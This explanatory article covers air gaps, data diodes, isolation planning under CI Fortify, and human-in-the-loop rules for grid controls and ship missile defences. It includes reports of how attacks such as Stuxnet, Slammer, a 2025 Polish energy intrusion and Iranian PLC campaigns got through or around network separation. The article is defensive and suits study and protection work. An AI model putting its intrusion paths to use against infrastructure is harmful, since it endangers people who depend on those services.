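# Air gaps and un-bypassable human oversight in military and critical infrastructure control systems

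## How control systems work and where people fit in

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and all less trusted systems. A human approval rule, in its strict form, prevents a machine from taking some grave action until a person authorises it. Engineers, governments and arms-control groups call for both safeguards in much the same places, such as missile batteries, nuclear forces, power grids, waterworks and chemical plants. In all of these, computers control dangerous equipment or weapons, and a mistimed command can kill people. The two safeguards act on different parts of a control system, which this section describes first.

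### A circuit breaker in a substation

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that measure and control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, counts industrial controls, transport systems, building automation and electronic door locks as OT in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. Most OT uses control loops. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch, makes the correction. The loop repeats continuously, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

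A circuit breaker, a heavy switch that can cut the current in a power line, is an actuator. It stands in a substation, the fenced yard where lines meet and voltages change. Many substations have no staff on site. The utility runs them from a control centre, often far away, through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which collects readings from scattered sites and sends commands back to them.

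Suppose a power line is carrying too much current. Sensors on the line measure the current, and a small computer in the substation, the remote terminal unit (RTU), gathers the readings. The control server at the control centre polls the RTU at fixed intervals; NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples. The readings then appear on the operator's screen, called the human-machine interface. The operator decides to take the line out of service, selects the breaker and orders it to open. The server sends the command to the RTU by radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite. The RTU energises the breaker's mechanism, the contacts separate, and the line goes dead. At the next poll the current reads zero, so the operator knows the command worked.

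The operator knows only what the screen shows, because nobody in the control centre sees the breaker itself at any point in this sequence. The reading that prompts the decision, the command that carries it out and the confirmation afterwards all pass through the same software and communication lines.

The breaker can also trip without an operator's involvement. The substation contains a protective relay, a device that detects faults such as short circuits and trips the breaker. According to NIST, such devices usually have local programming that lets them act without direct instructions from the control centre. They need to act on their own because a short circuit can wreck equipment before an operator has read the alarm.

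Plants that handle dangerous materials, typically chemical works, refineries and nuclear sites, often have a comparable layer called the safety instrumented system. This separate controller has its own sensors and actuators, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit.

### The Purdue levels, and why OT is not office IT

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort this equipment by its distance from the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, call the model a widely accepted framework in their joint guidance on artificial intelligence in OT. The first two columns below follow that guidance, and the third applies the model to the substation.

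| Level | What belongs there | In the substation example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Current sensor, circuit breaker |
| 1: Local controllers | RTUs and programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) | RTU, protective relay |
| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA and similar software, operators' screens | Control server, operator's screen |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee a whole site, databases of past readings | Archive of line currents |
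| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Billing, email, planning |

Most office networks connect to the internet, so the top levels of the network hierarchy are closest to outsiders. A demand for an air gap is a request that the owner disconnect the lower levels from the upper ones, usually at a point below level 4.

Equipment at the lower levels differs from office IT in ways that affect both air gaps and human oversight. Most obviously, a failure in OT can injure people, damage machinery or release something toxic, whereas a failure in an office system mostly means lost data, money or time. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore use "safety" on its own to mean only physical safety. NIST concludes, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

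Control systems also tolerate less delay than office networks. An email can arrive two seconds late without causing trouble, but many control loops cannot tolerate delay, and neither can an operator in an emergency. NIST therefore advises strict control over access to OT, as long as it does not interfere with the people operating the machines. For example, a login screen that keeps out strangers could also lock out the only operator on shift while pressure is rising.

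NIST puts the life of ordinary IT components at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Some OT runs on operating systems that the vendor no longer patches. When a patch is available, the owner has to test it thoroughly and schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, because a plant that runs continuously cannot simply reboot. Known vulnerabilities can therefore stay open for a long time, which partly explains the appeal of keeping outsiders away from the equipment altogether.

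### A missile defence on a ship

Weapon systems have the same structure. Aegis, which the US Navy first deployed in 1983 on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, defends ships against aircraft, missiles, and threats on and under the water. Dorina Watermolen, writing for the Navy laboratory that helps develop and test Aegis, describes the steps from detection to firing, which the system completes in seconds (Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*).

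The U.S. Navy's fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* describes a radar that detects objects automatically and can track more than 100 at once. A computer system named Command and Decision combines the radar's data with data from other sensors into a track, a continuously updated record of where one object is and where it is heading.

The next step is identification, which has no real counterpart in the substation. A track by itself shows that something is approaching at a certain speed and height, but not whether it is an enemy missile, a friendly fighter or an airliner. One aid is identification friend or foe, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Silence is weaker evidence than a reply, because a civil aircraft or a friendly one with a broken transponder may also fail to answer.

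If the crew judges the track hostile, operators select a weapon. Another computer, the Weapon Control System, calculates the timing, the point of interception and the firing parameters, as Watermolen explains. The missile leaves a vertical launcher in the ship's deck, and a fire control radar helps guide it to the target.

The radar is the sensor, the computers are the controller and the launcher is the actuator. The crew works from screens, as the grid operator does. But a grid operator who opens the wrong breaker can usually close it again, while a crew cannot undo shooting down the wrong aircraft.

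### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe a person's role in such a sequence. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot take the action until a person authorises it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene.

Under the usual official definition for weapons, a person is "in the loop" when the weapons "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". The US Department of Defense adopted this definition in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It requires two separate human acts, choosing the target and authorising the attack.

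The Department of Defense's main policy document that year, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), uses different terms. A "semi-autonomous" weapon is meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected. An "autonomous" weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive counts a "human-supervised" weapon, whose operator can step in and end an engagement, as autonomous. An autonomous weapon in official American usage may therefore have a person on the loop, and readers who take the word to mean that nobody is watching will misunderstand much of the debate.

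The department replaced this directive in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new text kept the definition of an autonomous weapon but dropped the word "human" before "operator". The 2012 glossary already defined an operator as a person, so the deletion does not necessarily change the meaning. Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Industrial engineers use the loop phrases even more loosely. NIST applies "human in the loop" to a monitoring system in which sensors only report to a person, who then sends a guard or switches on a cooling unit.

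When the grid operator orders the breaker open, the operator is in the loop, because the breaker doesn't open by that route without the order. Aegis also has a mode that keeps a human in the loop. In this mode, "Auto SM", the computers prepare the whole engagement, but the engagement itself "requires positive human action", according to a survey of autonomous weapons quoted in LIMSWiki's *Human-in-the-loop*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

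Now suppose the utility installs software that restores supply after a fault by opening and closing breakers in sequence, while the operator watches with a stop button. The operator is then on the loop. The US Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes a similar arrangement in the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines radar tracks with friend-or-foe signals and then either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons. Both modes use the same sensors and computers. Switching to automatic is enough to move the crew from in the loop to on it, provided that someone is watching and can stop the firing.

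Militaries already use weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites Aegis, the Patriot air defence system and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun used as a ship's last defence.

The protective relay puts the human out of the loop. Engineers chose its settings in advance, and someone can disable it for maintenance, but no one can stop a particular trip in the fraction of a second it takes. A ship's weapon in automatic mode comes close to this if the engagement is over before the person at the console can react, even though that person is still formally on the loop.

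Whether a substation has a human in the loop depends on the action and the route by which the command arrives. A person is in the loop when an operator opens a breaker, but not when a relay opens the same breaker. In its considerations for designing OT, NIST says that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, but that automatic controllers may be necessary because people may be unable to meet the timing requirements.

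### Limiting access and limiting action

An air gap limits who can reach the controls, while an approval rule limits what the controls may do without human authorization. Either safeguard can work while the other fails, and much of the confusion about them comes from treating them as stronger and weaker versions of one protection. For example, an isolated ship can carry a weapon in automatic mode, and the isolation does not limit what that weapon fires at.

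In the war in Afghanistan, human judgment failed without any intruder in a control system. The research organisation CNA (2018) reported that misidentification caused about half of all the civilian casualties attributed to US forces there. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A helicopter crew aimed at a convoy carrying women and children, believing it was preventing an attack. Even a complete air gap would not have helped, because a person assessed the target and authorised the shot, which is all that an approval rule can require. CNA concluded that a human in the loop for trigger-pull decisions will not eliminate the risk to civilians. Its figure is a share of casualties rather than of decisions, so it does not show how often human approval goes wrong or whether a machine would have done better.

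In the reverse case, a hypothetical substation has no air gap because its owner has connected the control network to the office network for convenience. An intruder enters through the office network, reaches the control server and sends a command to open a breaker. The command reaches the RTU, but the breaker does not open because the owner has also wired a key switch into the circuit that carries remote commands. The breaker responds to those commands only after a staff member turns the key on site.

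With the key in place, every legitimate remote command also needs someone at the substation. The owner must exempt the relay's route from this rule, because a short circuit does its damage long before anyone could drive there. The intruder can also still tamper with what the staff see, and an honest employee may turn the key if false readings show a dangerous overload on a healthy line.

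## What a physical air gap protects against

At the hypothetical substation, an air gap between the office and control networks would have left the intruder no path to the control server. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an arrangement in which two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, under a person's control. In its example, computers A and B are on opposite sides of a room, and someone carries a disk from one to the other.

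That definition leaves out wireless connections. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes Ben Wilson's 2022 suggestion to add "or wirelessly", made in a discussion of security rules for companies that issue website certificates. Industrial plants need the broader definition because a laptop with Wi-Fi or a sensor with a mobile modem can connect two networks that no cable joins.

Data can still cross an air gap if someone carries it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warns in its advice on linking networks that anyone who passes a memory stick between two systems has in effect bridged the gap. The agency also uses the term more loosely, for networks that only software or encryption keeps apart. So calling a system "air-gapped" may mean that no cable connects it to other networks, as the strict definition requires,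 or only that outsiders should be unable to use the cable.

### Separation, isolation and the gap itself

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance from Australian, American and other allied agencies, explains how to cut vital control systems off from other networks. It distinguishes physical separation from isolation. A control network is physically separate if it shares no active equipment with other networks. It has its own switches, routers and computers, and nobody on another network can control its backup power. Isolation is the ability to disconnect from all other networks and keep operating.

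Suppose a utility runs its control network on separate equipment but leaves one cable, with a firewall, connecting it to the office network. The control network has physical separation but no air gap. Unplugging the cable creates an air gap, and if the control room keeps working, the utility has shown that it can isolate the network. But if the server that checks passwords is in the office, operators will be unable to log in and use the control room.

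Being able to isolate a control network doesn't protect it until someone disconnects it. Before then, the network is only as safe as its firewall, whereas a permanent air gap protects it all the time. Utilities accept the weaker arrangement because they want the connection during normal operation.

The agencies do not rank every method in a single list, but their judgements add up to an order:

1. Physical isolation, which they call "the most effective form of protection".
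2. Data diodes, which pass data one way only, and cross-domain solutions, which inspect whatever passes. Both can give "a high assurance of protection" if the owner designs, configures and maintains them well.
3. Strong encryption over lines that the operator does not control.
4. Administrative controls, meaning settings on shared equipment, which are "minimally effective".

The middle of this order is rough because the methods do different jobs. A diode controls traffic between a trusted network and a less trusted one, while encryption connects two trusted sites across someone else's network. The agencies also don't give figures for how many attacks each method has stopped, so the order is based on their judgement and on the fairly safe reasoning that an attacker can't misconfigure a connection that doesn't exist.

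### How a data diode works

Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks*, a manufacturer's account, describes a data diode as two circuits, one that can only send and one that can only receive. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a light source in the sending circuit to a light detector in the receiving circuit. The receiving side has nothing that can emit light, so no signal can travel back. A firewall filters traffic in software, and an intruder or a careless administrator can change its rules. NIST notes that firewalls are nonetheless typically the main protection for OT devices, partly because they are flexible.

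The owner must choose which way the diode points. A utility that wants to send line readings to its planners points the diode outward, so that readings can leave but no command can enter. NIST explains that a diode between levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model can protect the field devices, local controllers and supervisory software from an attack that starts at a higher level. A military intelligence network may instead need an inward diode, which lets data in but no secrets out. Malware can still enter through an inward diode, but it cannot send anything back.

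Many ordinary protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data) fail on a one-way link because they expect a reply. The most familiar is the Transmission Control Protocol, or TCP. To open a TCP connection, the first computer sends a request, the second answers, and the first confirms. After this "handshake", the receiver acknowledges what arrives, and the sender repeats anything unacknowledged. Across a diode, the opening request gets through but the answer does not, so the sender tries again a few times and gives up. *CI Fortify* names dropped handshakes as one way a badly deployed diode can harm a plant's operation.

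Engineers get round this by putting a proxy, a stand-in computer, on each side of the diode, as Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?* explains. The proxy on the sending side completes the handshake and accepts the data as if it were the destination. It passes the data through the diode by a method that needs no reply, such as the User Datagram Protocol (UDP). The second proxy then opens a new connection to the real destination. The original sender receives its acknowledgement from the nearby proxy and can't detect data lost further along, so somebody has to watch for gaps at the receiving end.

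Proxies cannot make a diode workable when the sender needs the content of the reply. The control server needs the answers to its polls, so a single diode between the control centre and the substation would break the control loop. A diode is better suited to the boundary with the office network, where readings only need to travel outward.

### Inspected crossings, encrypted tunnels and shared switches

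Some organisations need traffic in both directions between a sensitive network and a less trusted one. They can use a cross-domain solution, which blocks all data except what fits rules set in advance. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Cross-Domain Solutions 101* distinguishes access systems, which let someone view several networks from one machine, from transfer systems, which move data between them. A two-way transfer system commonly uses a pair of diodes pointing in opposite directions, with separate filters on each path. The filters may take a file apart, discard whatever does not belong in that type of file and rebuild it to remove hidden malicious code.

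According to the Australian Signals Directorate, a cross-domain solution is unlikely to eliminate leaks when it handles complex files, because people can hide data inside legitimate data in practically unlimited ways. It can only reduce how much data leaks this way. The agency also cautions that human reviewers who approve each release are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the volume grows. A cross-domain solution is also expensive to run, needs tailoring to each use, and remains a permanent connection between networks even when it is well guarded.

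Encryption protects messages that travel between sites over lines the operator does not control. The utility in the substation example may send its commands over a telephone company's lines, and the agencies want operators to treat any such carrier as "untrusted and potentially hostile". An encrypted tunnel scrambles each message at one site and unscrambles it at the other, so that a person in the middle can neither read the message nor alter it unnoticed. The operator should use a dedicated encryption device rather than the encryption built into OT equipment. A tunnel cannot guarantee availability, because whoever controls the line can still cut it, so the agencies also want operators to have a plan for losing the link.

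Administrative controls are the weakest form of separation. A virtual local area network (VLAN) divides the traffic on one physical switch into groups that cannot normally reach each other. The division exists only in the switch's settings, so anyone who gains control of the switch can undo it. The agencies accept VLANs as an interim measure but warn operators not to rely on them long term. They have similar reservations about Multiprotocol Label Switching, which carriers use to label customers' traffic and keep it apart, and about software that configures a whole network from one place.

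### Threat by threat

| Threat | Does a complete air gap stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder working over the internet or through the office network | Yes | The intruder has no network path to the controls. |
| Ransomware spreading from office computers | Yes | The program cannot copy itself across. The plant may still stop if it depends on office systems. |
| Live remote command of malware already inside | Yes | The attacker can neither send it new instructions nor receive data from it. Instructions written into it beforehand still run. |
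| A malicious, deceived or careless insider | No | The insider already works on the protected side. |
| An infected memory stick or maintenance laptop | No | A person carries it across the gap. |
| A compromised supplier | No | Staff install the tampered equipment or update themselves. |
| False sensor readings | No | A faulty or altered sensor misleads the controller and the operator from inside. |
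| Design faults | No | The system fails without any attacker. |

The third row matters a good deal in practice, because an attacker who can watch a plant and adjust the malware day by day can correct mistakes and choose when to strike. If the plant is air-gapped, the attacker has to work out everything in advance. This doesn't make an attack impossible, but it requires much better knowledge of the target, which probably rules out most of the people who might try one.

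Sensors also limit the protection, because a control system has to take in information about the physical world and no network rule can filter that information. A ship's missile defence, for example, is designed to receive radar echoes and friend-or-foe replies from outside. An enemy who can shape what the radar detects can influence how the ship responds without touching its network. Someone who can physically tamper with a grid operator's current sensor can influence the grid's control system in the same way.

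### CI Fortify and the ability to disconnect

Most utilities cannot operate with a permanent air gap, so governments have turned to isolation on demand. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) set a target for infrastructure operators. They should be able to isolate vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely. The agency defines critical services as those that people need to survive or that support national security and economic stability.

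CISA launched an American version, also named CI Fortify, on 5 May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the initiative asks operators to prepare for "weeks to months" in isolation and that CISA had begun pilot assessments of individual operators. CISA's regional offices, which are to play a key role in the assessments, had lost many staff to layoffs and retirements. CI Fortify is not binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in a note to clients, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), that courts, insurers and regulators may measure operators against it after an incident.

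CISA says operators should expect telephone, internet and supplier connections to be unreliable in a conflict, and should expect attackers to have some access to the control network already. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, objects that attackers often get in long before a crisis, and that an operator without controls inside the network gains too little from cutting it off. Greatwood's firm sells such controls, but the point holds. The Australian plan addresses this problem by pairing isolation with rebuilding. Malware may have done damage before the disconnection or may be set to do so afterwards, so operators need tested offline backups and spare equipment within reach.

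On 28 July 2026 the Australian and American agencies, with the FBI and partners including Canada and New Zealand, published the detailed method, *CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems*. In its announcement CISA (2026) called physical isolation "the most risk-effective solution". The method has six steps:

1. Identify the vital systems, meaning the smallest set that can deliver the critical service.
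2. Identify the critical customers, such as military bases and hospitals, and set a target for what they must receive, for example in megawatts or gallons a day.
3. Group equipment by how critical it is and how exposed it is to threats.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities, and note where traffic passes over carriers, radio or satellite.
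5. Build the separation and the points at which staff can disconnect.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The second step suits some industries better than others. An electricity company with reduced capacity can supply one customer ahead of another, but Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that water systems are not designed to work that way.

Step 5 is where operators are likely to find connections they had forgotten. Control systems often lean on services that the office IT department runs, and nobody notices until the link goes. The agencies list many of these dependencies:

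- **Identity.** The server that checks operators' passwords may be in the office, as in the example above.
- **Time.** Control computers often take the time from an office or internet source. Once their clocks drift apart, engineers can no longer tell in what order events at different substations happened.
- **Storage and computing.** A control server may keep its data on shared office disks, or may itself be a virtual machine on hardware that it shares with office programs.
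- **Power.** Someone on the office network may be able to switch off the backup supply or the generators. The web edition by CISA and ASD's ACSC adds cooling and physical security systems, such as door locks, to the equipment that operators should manage only from the most critical network.

Backups, network addresses and the certificates computers use to prove their identity can cause the same trouble, as can contracts. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA has asked suppliers to look for contract and licensing terms that would block isolation. For example, a control program that must confirm its licence online might stop working during an emergency. The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system may leave some of its dependencies connected and so fail to reveal them.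 They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan, because staff may not be able to open the electronic one.

Some operators cannot fully isolate their vital systems because their service depends on the internet, their sites are hundreds of kilometres apart, or safety requires a connection. An operator with its own fibre between sites can reserve particular strands or wavelengths for those systems. One that has to rent lines should encrypt the traffic and plan for an outage. The agencies advise all such operators to strengthen the boundary around the control network, consider a cross-domain solution and be able to rebuild quickly. An operator that relies on VLANs in the meantime must also protect the connections administrators use to configure the network, because an attacker who takes over those connections can remove the separation.

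### A power company disconnects in five stages

Disconnecting everything at the first alarm would be costly, so the agencies suggest disconnecting gradually and illustrate this with a fictitious electricity transmission company. They list the stages but not their effects. To see the effects, suppose the company's engineers and suppliers sometimes work from home, its control software automatically sends data to the office, and it exchanges live readings with neighbouring grid companies. It also has a link to the independent system operator, which balances supply and demand across the region.

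**In stage 1, remote workers lose access to the control network.** Their sessions run through a jump host, an intermediate computer that staff log in to first. A thief with a home worker's password can no longer use it to reach the controls. An attacker who has taken over an office computer can still reach them, because office staff keep the same kind of access. Specialists who used to diagnose faults from home at night now have to drive in, and the supplier's engineers have to travel to the site.

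**In stage 2, staff on the premises lose remote access too.** Engineers must now walk to the control room, or drive to a substation, to examine equipment or change its settings. An attacker inside the office network can no longer use the jump host. But the automatic data links between the office and the control network still run, and a skilled attacker may be able to break into a server at the control end of one.

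**In stage 3, the company cuts every connection between its office and control systems.** Ransomware in the office can no longer spread to the controls, and an attacker in the office network would need someone to carry a file across. This is the first stage that seriously disrupts the rest of the business. Billing and planning stop receiving data, maintenance orders no longer arrive automatically, and software updates need another way in. Any dependency the company missed in step 5 becomes apparent. Attackers who have broken into a neighbouring grid company or the system operator still have a network route to the controls, and malware already in the control systems might receive commands through it.

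**In stage 4, the company disconnects lower-priority links to other companies' control systems.** Suppose these links are to neighbouring companies. The operators can no longer see conditions beyond their own company's borders, so the energy management system, which calculates how power will flow through the grid, has less complete data. Staff can phone the neighbouring companies, but they get only one reading at a time. The system operator is now the only outside organisation that an attacker could compromise to reach the company's control system over a network.

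**In stage 5, the company isolates its control systems completely.** It loses its automatic data exchange with the system operator, which loses its live view of the company's lines. The two control rooms must coordinate by voice, and CISA assumes the telephone network may also be unreliable, so they need an emergency channel arranged beforehand. The protective relays keep working because they act on local settings.

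Once the last link to outside networks is removed, an outside attacker has no network route in, provided the company owns the lines between the control centre and the substations. If it rents them, it has to rely on its encryption or post staff at the substations. The remaining threats are insiders, infected memory sticks, tampered spare parts, and malware that an attacker planted earlier and set to act on its own.

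The company cuts its least useful connections first and its most useful one, the link to the system operator, last. Rehearsing only the first two stages therefore does not prepare it to work without that link. An attacker who comes in through the system operator also keeps a route until the final stage, and going slowly gives an intruder already in the network time to notice and act. The agencies want companies to decide in advance what conditions trigger each stage, and insist that any gradual plan still aim for total isolation.

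### What isolation costs

The agencies admit that air gaps have several drawbacks, the first being that isolated systems miss security patches. While the gap holds, missing patches matter less than they would on a connected network, because most of those who might exploit a known weakness cannot reach the system. An insider or malware on a memory stick can still exploit it.

Isolation also prevents an outside security firm from monitoring the control network for intrusions just when an intrusion is most likely. A one-way data diode could keep sending readings and security records out, and the agencies allow for this, although a network with a diode no longer has an air gap in the strict sense. Staff inside also have to check the isolation itself. The agencies recommend regularly testing whether either network can reach the other, since a colleague under pressure may plug a cable back in.

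Updates, settings and reports still have to move when the network is cut, so people carry them on memory sticks. Operators commonly scan each stick first on a separate computer, a practice known as sheep dipping. That computer detects new malware only if it receives updates, which it may not get during isolation. Cutting the network therefore increases the use of memory sticks, a route the air gap does not protect, and may weaken the check on them.

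The biggest burden of isolation is probably labour. The Australian Signals Directorate states that isolation "will break businesses processes", and that people will have to do manually most of what used to happen automatically across the boundary. A utility can manage this for a weekend with overtime, but three months would be much harder, especially if other operators are competing for the same contractors, fuel and spare parts. Tired staff make mistakes when they copy figures from one screen to another, and in a control room some of those mistakes affect the equipment.

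The risks postponed by isolation return together when operators reconnect a system to outside networks after it has gone three months without patches and taken in files from dozens of memory sticks. The agencies tell operators to plan for reconnection too, which in practice means patching and checking the control systems before plugging the cable back in.

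## How air gaps are lost in practice

Some owners reconnect a system deliberately and know that the air gap is gone. Others lose the gap without noticing, or believe in one that never existed. These unnoticed failures are of three kinds, though news reports tend to describe them all as attackers "jumping" the gap. At some sites, the gap was real and somebody carried malware across it. At others, staff or suppliers had already joined the networks with a link that everyone else had forgotten or never knew about. At thousands more, the controller was on the internet. Only cases of the first kind can show how well an air gap works.

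### Malware carried across a real gap

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known program to have crossed an air gap. It attacked uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, whose control network was not connected to the internet. Analysts at the security company Symantec traced the infections they could examine to five organisations in Iran, which other researchers later identified as industrial firms. Someone with access to the plant, perhaps an unwitting contractor, probably carried it in on a USB stick or a laptop. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has confirmed it.

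Inside the plant, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges to damage them while sending the operators readings it had recorded during normal operation. The operators could have stopped the centrifuges but saw no reason to. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the attack may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

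Stuxnet crossed the gap, but the gap made the attackers' work much harder. They had to write the program's instructions beforehand, so they needed to know which controllers the plant used and how its engineers had arranged the centrifuges. They also had little control over where the program spread. It infected roughly 100,000 computers by Symantec's count, most of them in Iran, and researchers found it outside the plant and published their analyses.

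In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program on it, Agent.btz, spread through the military's unclassified networks and into classified ones, which the Pentagon keeps separate from the internet. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed the episode in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. According to press accounts, the clean-up took more than a year, and the Pentagon banned USB drives in the meantime. It is not publicly known whether any secrets reached the attackers. The classified networks had a great many users worldwide, and the gap could fail at any computer with a working USB port. An air gap around a single control room can fail in far fewer places.

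ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared all 17 families of malware then known to target air-gapped networks, the oldest and newest of them some 15 years apart. Every family used USB drives to move data in and out, and every family served some form of espionage. A drive carries the malware in, picks up files, and delivers them when someone next plugs it into a computer with an internet connection. New instructions can travel inward the same way. If staff keep moving drives between the two sides, an air gap therefore slows an intruder's communications but doesn't stop them. Spies can tolerate the delay, but it usually prevents a saboteur from controlling machinery while it runs.

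Attackers still use USB drives to reach isolated systems. The security company ESET reported in October 2024 that a group called GoldenJackal had developed two separate toolsets for this in about five years. The group used one at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and the other at a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024. Researchers have also shown in laboratories that a computer can leak data through faint radio waves, sound, light or heat, but none of the attack tools publicly known when ESET compared them relied on this.

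Seventeen is a minimum, since it includes only malware that has been found, and malware is hard to find on an isolated network. Because the malware arrives on USB drives, ESET recommends disabling or removing USB ports wherever staff can do without them, cleaning every drive before it is plugged in, and preventing computers from running programs stored on the drives.

### Links that closed the gap unnoticed

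On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer, a self-copying program with no particular target, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The plant's owner had a firewall that would have blocked it, but a contractor's private line into the owner's office network bypassed the firewall. The worm entered through that line, spread from the office network to the plant network, and produced so much traffic that computers there stopped working. Operators lost the display that summarises the reactor's safety readings for nearly five hours, and another monitoring computer for about six. The public was in no danger because the reactor had been shut for repairs for almost a year and the older analogue instruments kept working.

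Davis-Besse did not have an air gap in the strict sense, because its plant network connected to the office network. It relied on a firewall instead, and the people who trusted the firewall did not know that a contractor's line bypassed it. Whoever installed the line presumably just wanted the contractor to be able to work. A real gap between the office and plant networks would have kept Slammer out of the plant, because the worm spread only over networks.

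A more recent case, in Poland, involved a deliberate attacker and a much longer chain of links. Early on 29 December 2025, a steam turbine stopped at a plant that generates electricity and supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The plant's process water treatment system also stopped. Staff assumed that a contractor doing maintenance had made a mistake, so they reported the event only for information. But attackers had struck 30 wind and solar sites and a larger heat and power plant elsewhere in Poland that same day, which made the national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, suspicious. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the attackers got in, which took investigators more than three months to discover.

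The attackers had operated from a small controller with a built-in mobile modem. The investigators first assumed that someone had accidentally exposed it to the internet, but a check of Polish internet addresses ruled that out. The controller was on a private APN (access point name), a closed section of a mobile network whose devices communicate without using the public internet. The local electricity distributor managed the APN and used it to reach equipment at wind farms and power plants.

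The attackers got in at a wind farm through an internet-facing security device that required a password but no second proof of identity. They then reached a mobile router. The distribution company had required a simple serial connection for its own data link to the wind farm's equipment, and the installer had complied, but nobody had set a rule for the router's management connection, which ran to the wind farm's ordinary network. The attackers used that connection to get onto the private APN, where a configuration error let any device contact any other. They searched it until they found the heating plant's controller, which still had its factory password and was connected to the plant's control network.

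They then explored the plant's network for a week. On 29 December they were active in it from about 5:30 in the morning until after 10, including when the staff began repairs at about 7:30. The operators reset the locked controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs. This kept the outage short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity, but it erased records that the investigators could have used.

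Every link on this path had an ordinary purpose, and each organisation probably saw only its own part. The plant's staff could have inspected every cable they owned and still believed nobody on the internet could reach their controls. CERT Polska found in surveys that the same configuration was common in Poland, and believes it is widespread abroad. The team advises plants to treat a private APN as an untrusted network, and to trust it no more than the internet if they cannot check how it is set up.

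Nine days before these findings came out, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) listed private APNs among the isolated arrangements that water utilities and other operators should consider. The two pieces of advice are compatible. Moving a modem from a public address to a private network improves security by making it much harder to find, but it does not create an air gap. The utility still needs a barrier between the modem and the controls.

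### Controllers that were on the internet all along

The American notice concerned equipment that had no air gap to begin with. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) often sit at unstaffed sites such as pumping stations, and a mobile modem allows an engineer to adjust one without driving there. If the modem has a public IP address and little protection, anyone on the internet can try to adjust the controller too.

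Since at least March 2026, a group affiliated with Iran has disrupted PLCs at American water, energy and local government sites, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026). The attackers connected over the internet, altered the controllers' programs and changed the figures on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site the altered program kept the normal functions running but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits, so an operator could have approved every command without knowing that the limits were gone.

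The same authorities blame CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, for a similar campaign that began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 devices. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, traces how the group moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. The group attacked targets in Britain and the United States, and relied on finding equipment that could be reached from the internet.

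Starting on 27 July 2026, water utilities in at least seven states reported attacks to the FBI. The attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of PLCs, which stopped staff from monitoring the equipment and, in some cases, from controlling it. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The damage depended partly on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could still run the equipment by hand. The FBI and EPA did not say who was responsible.

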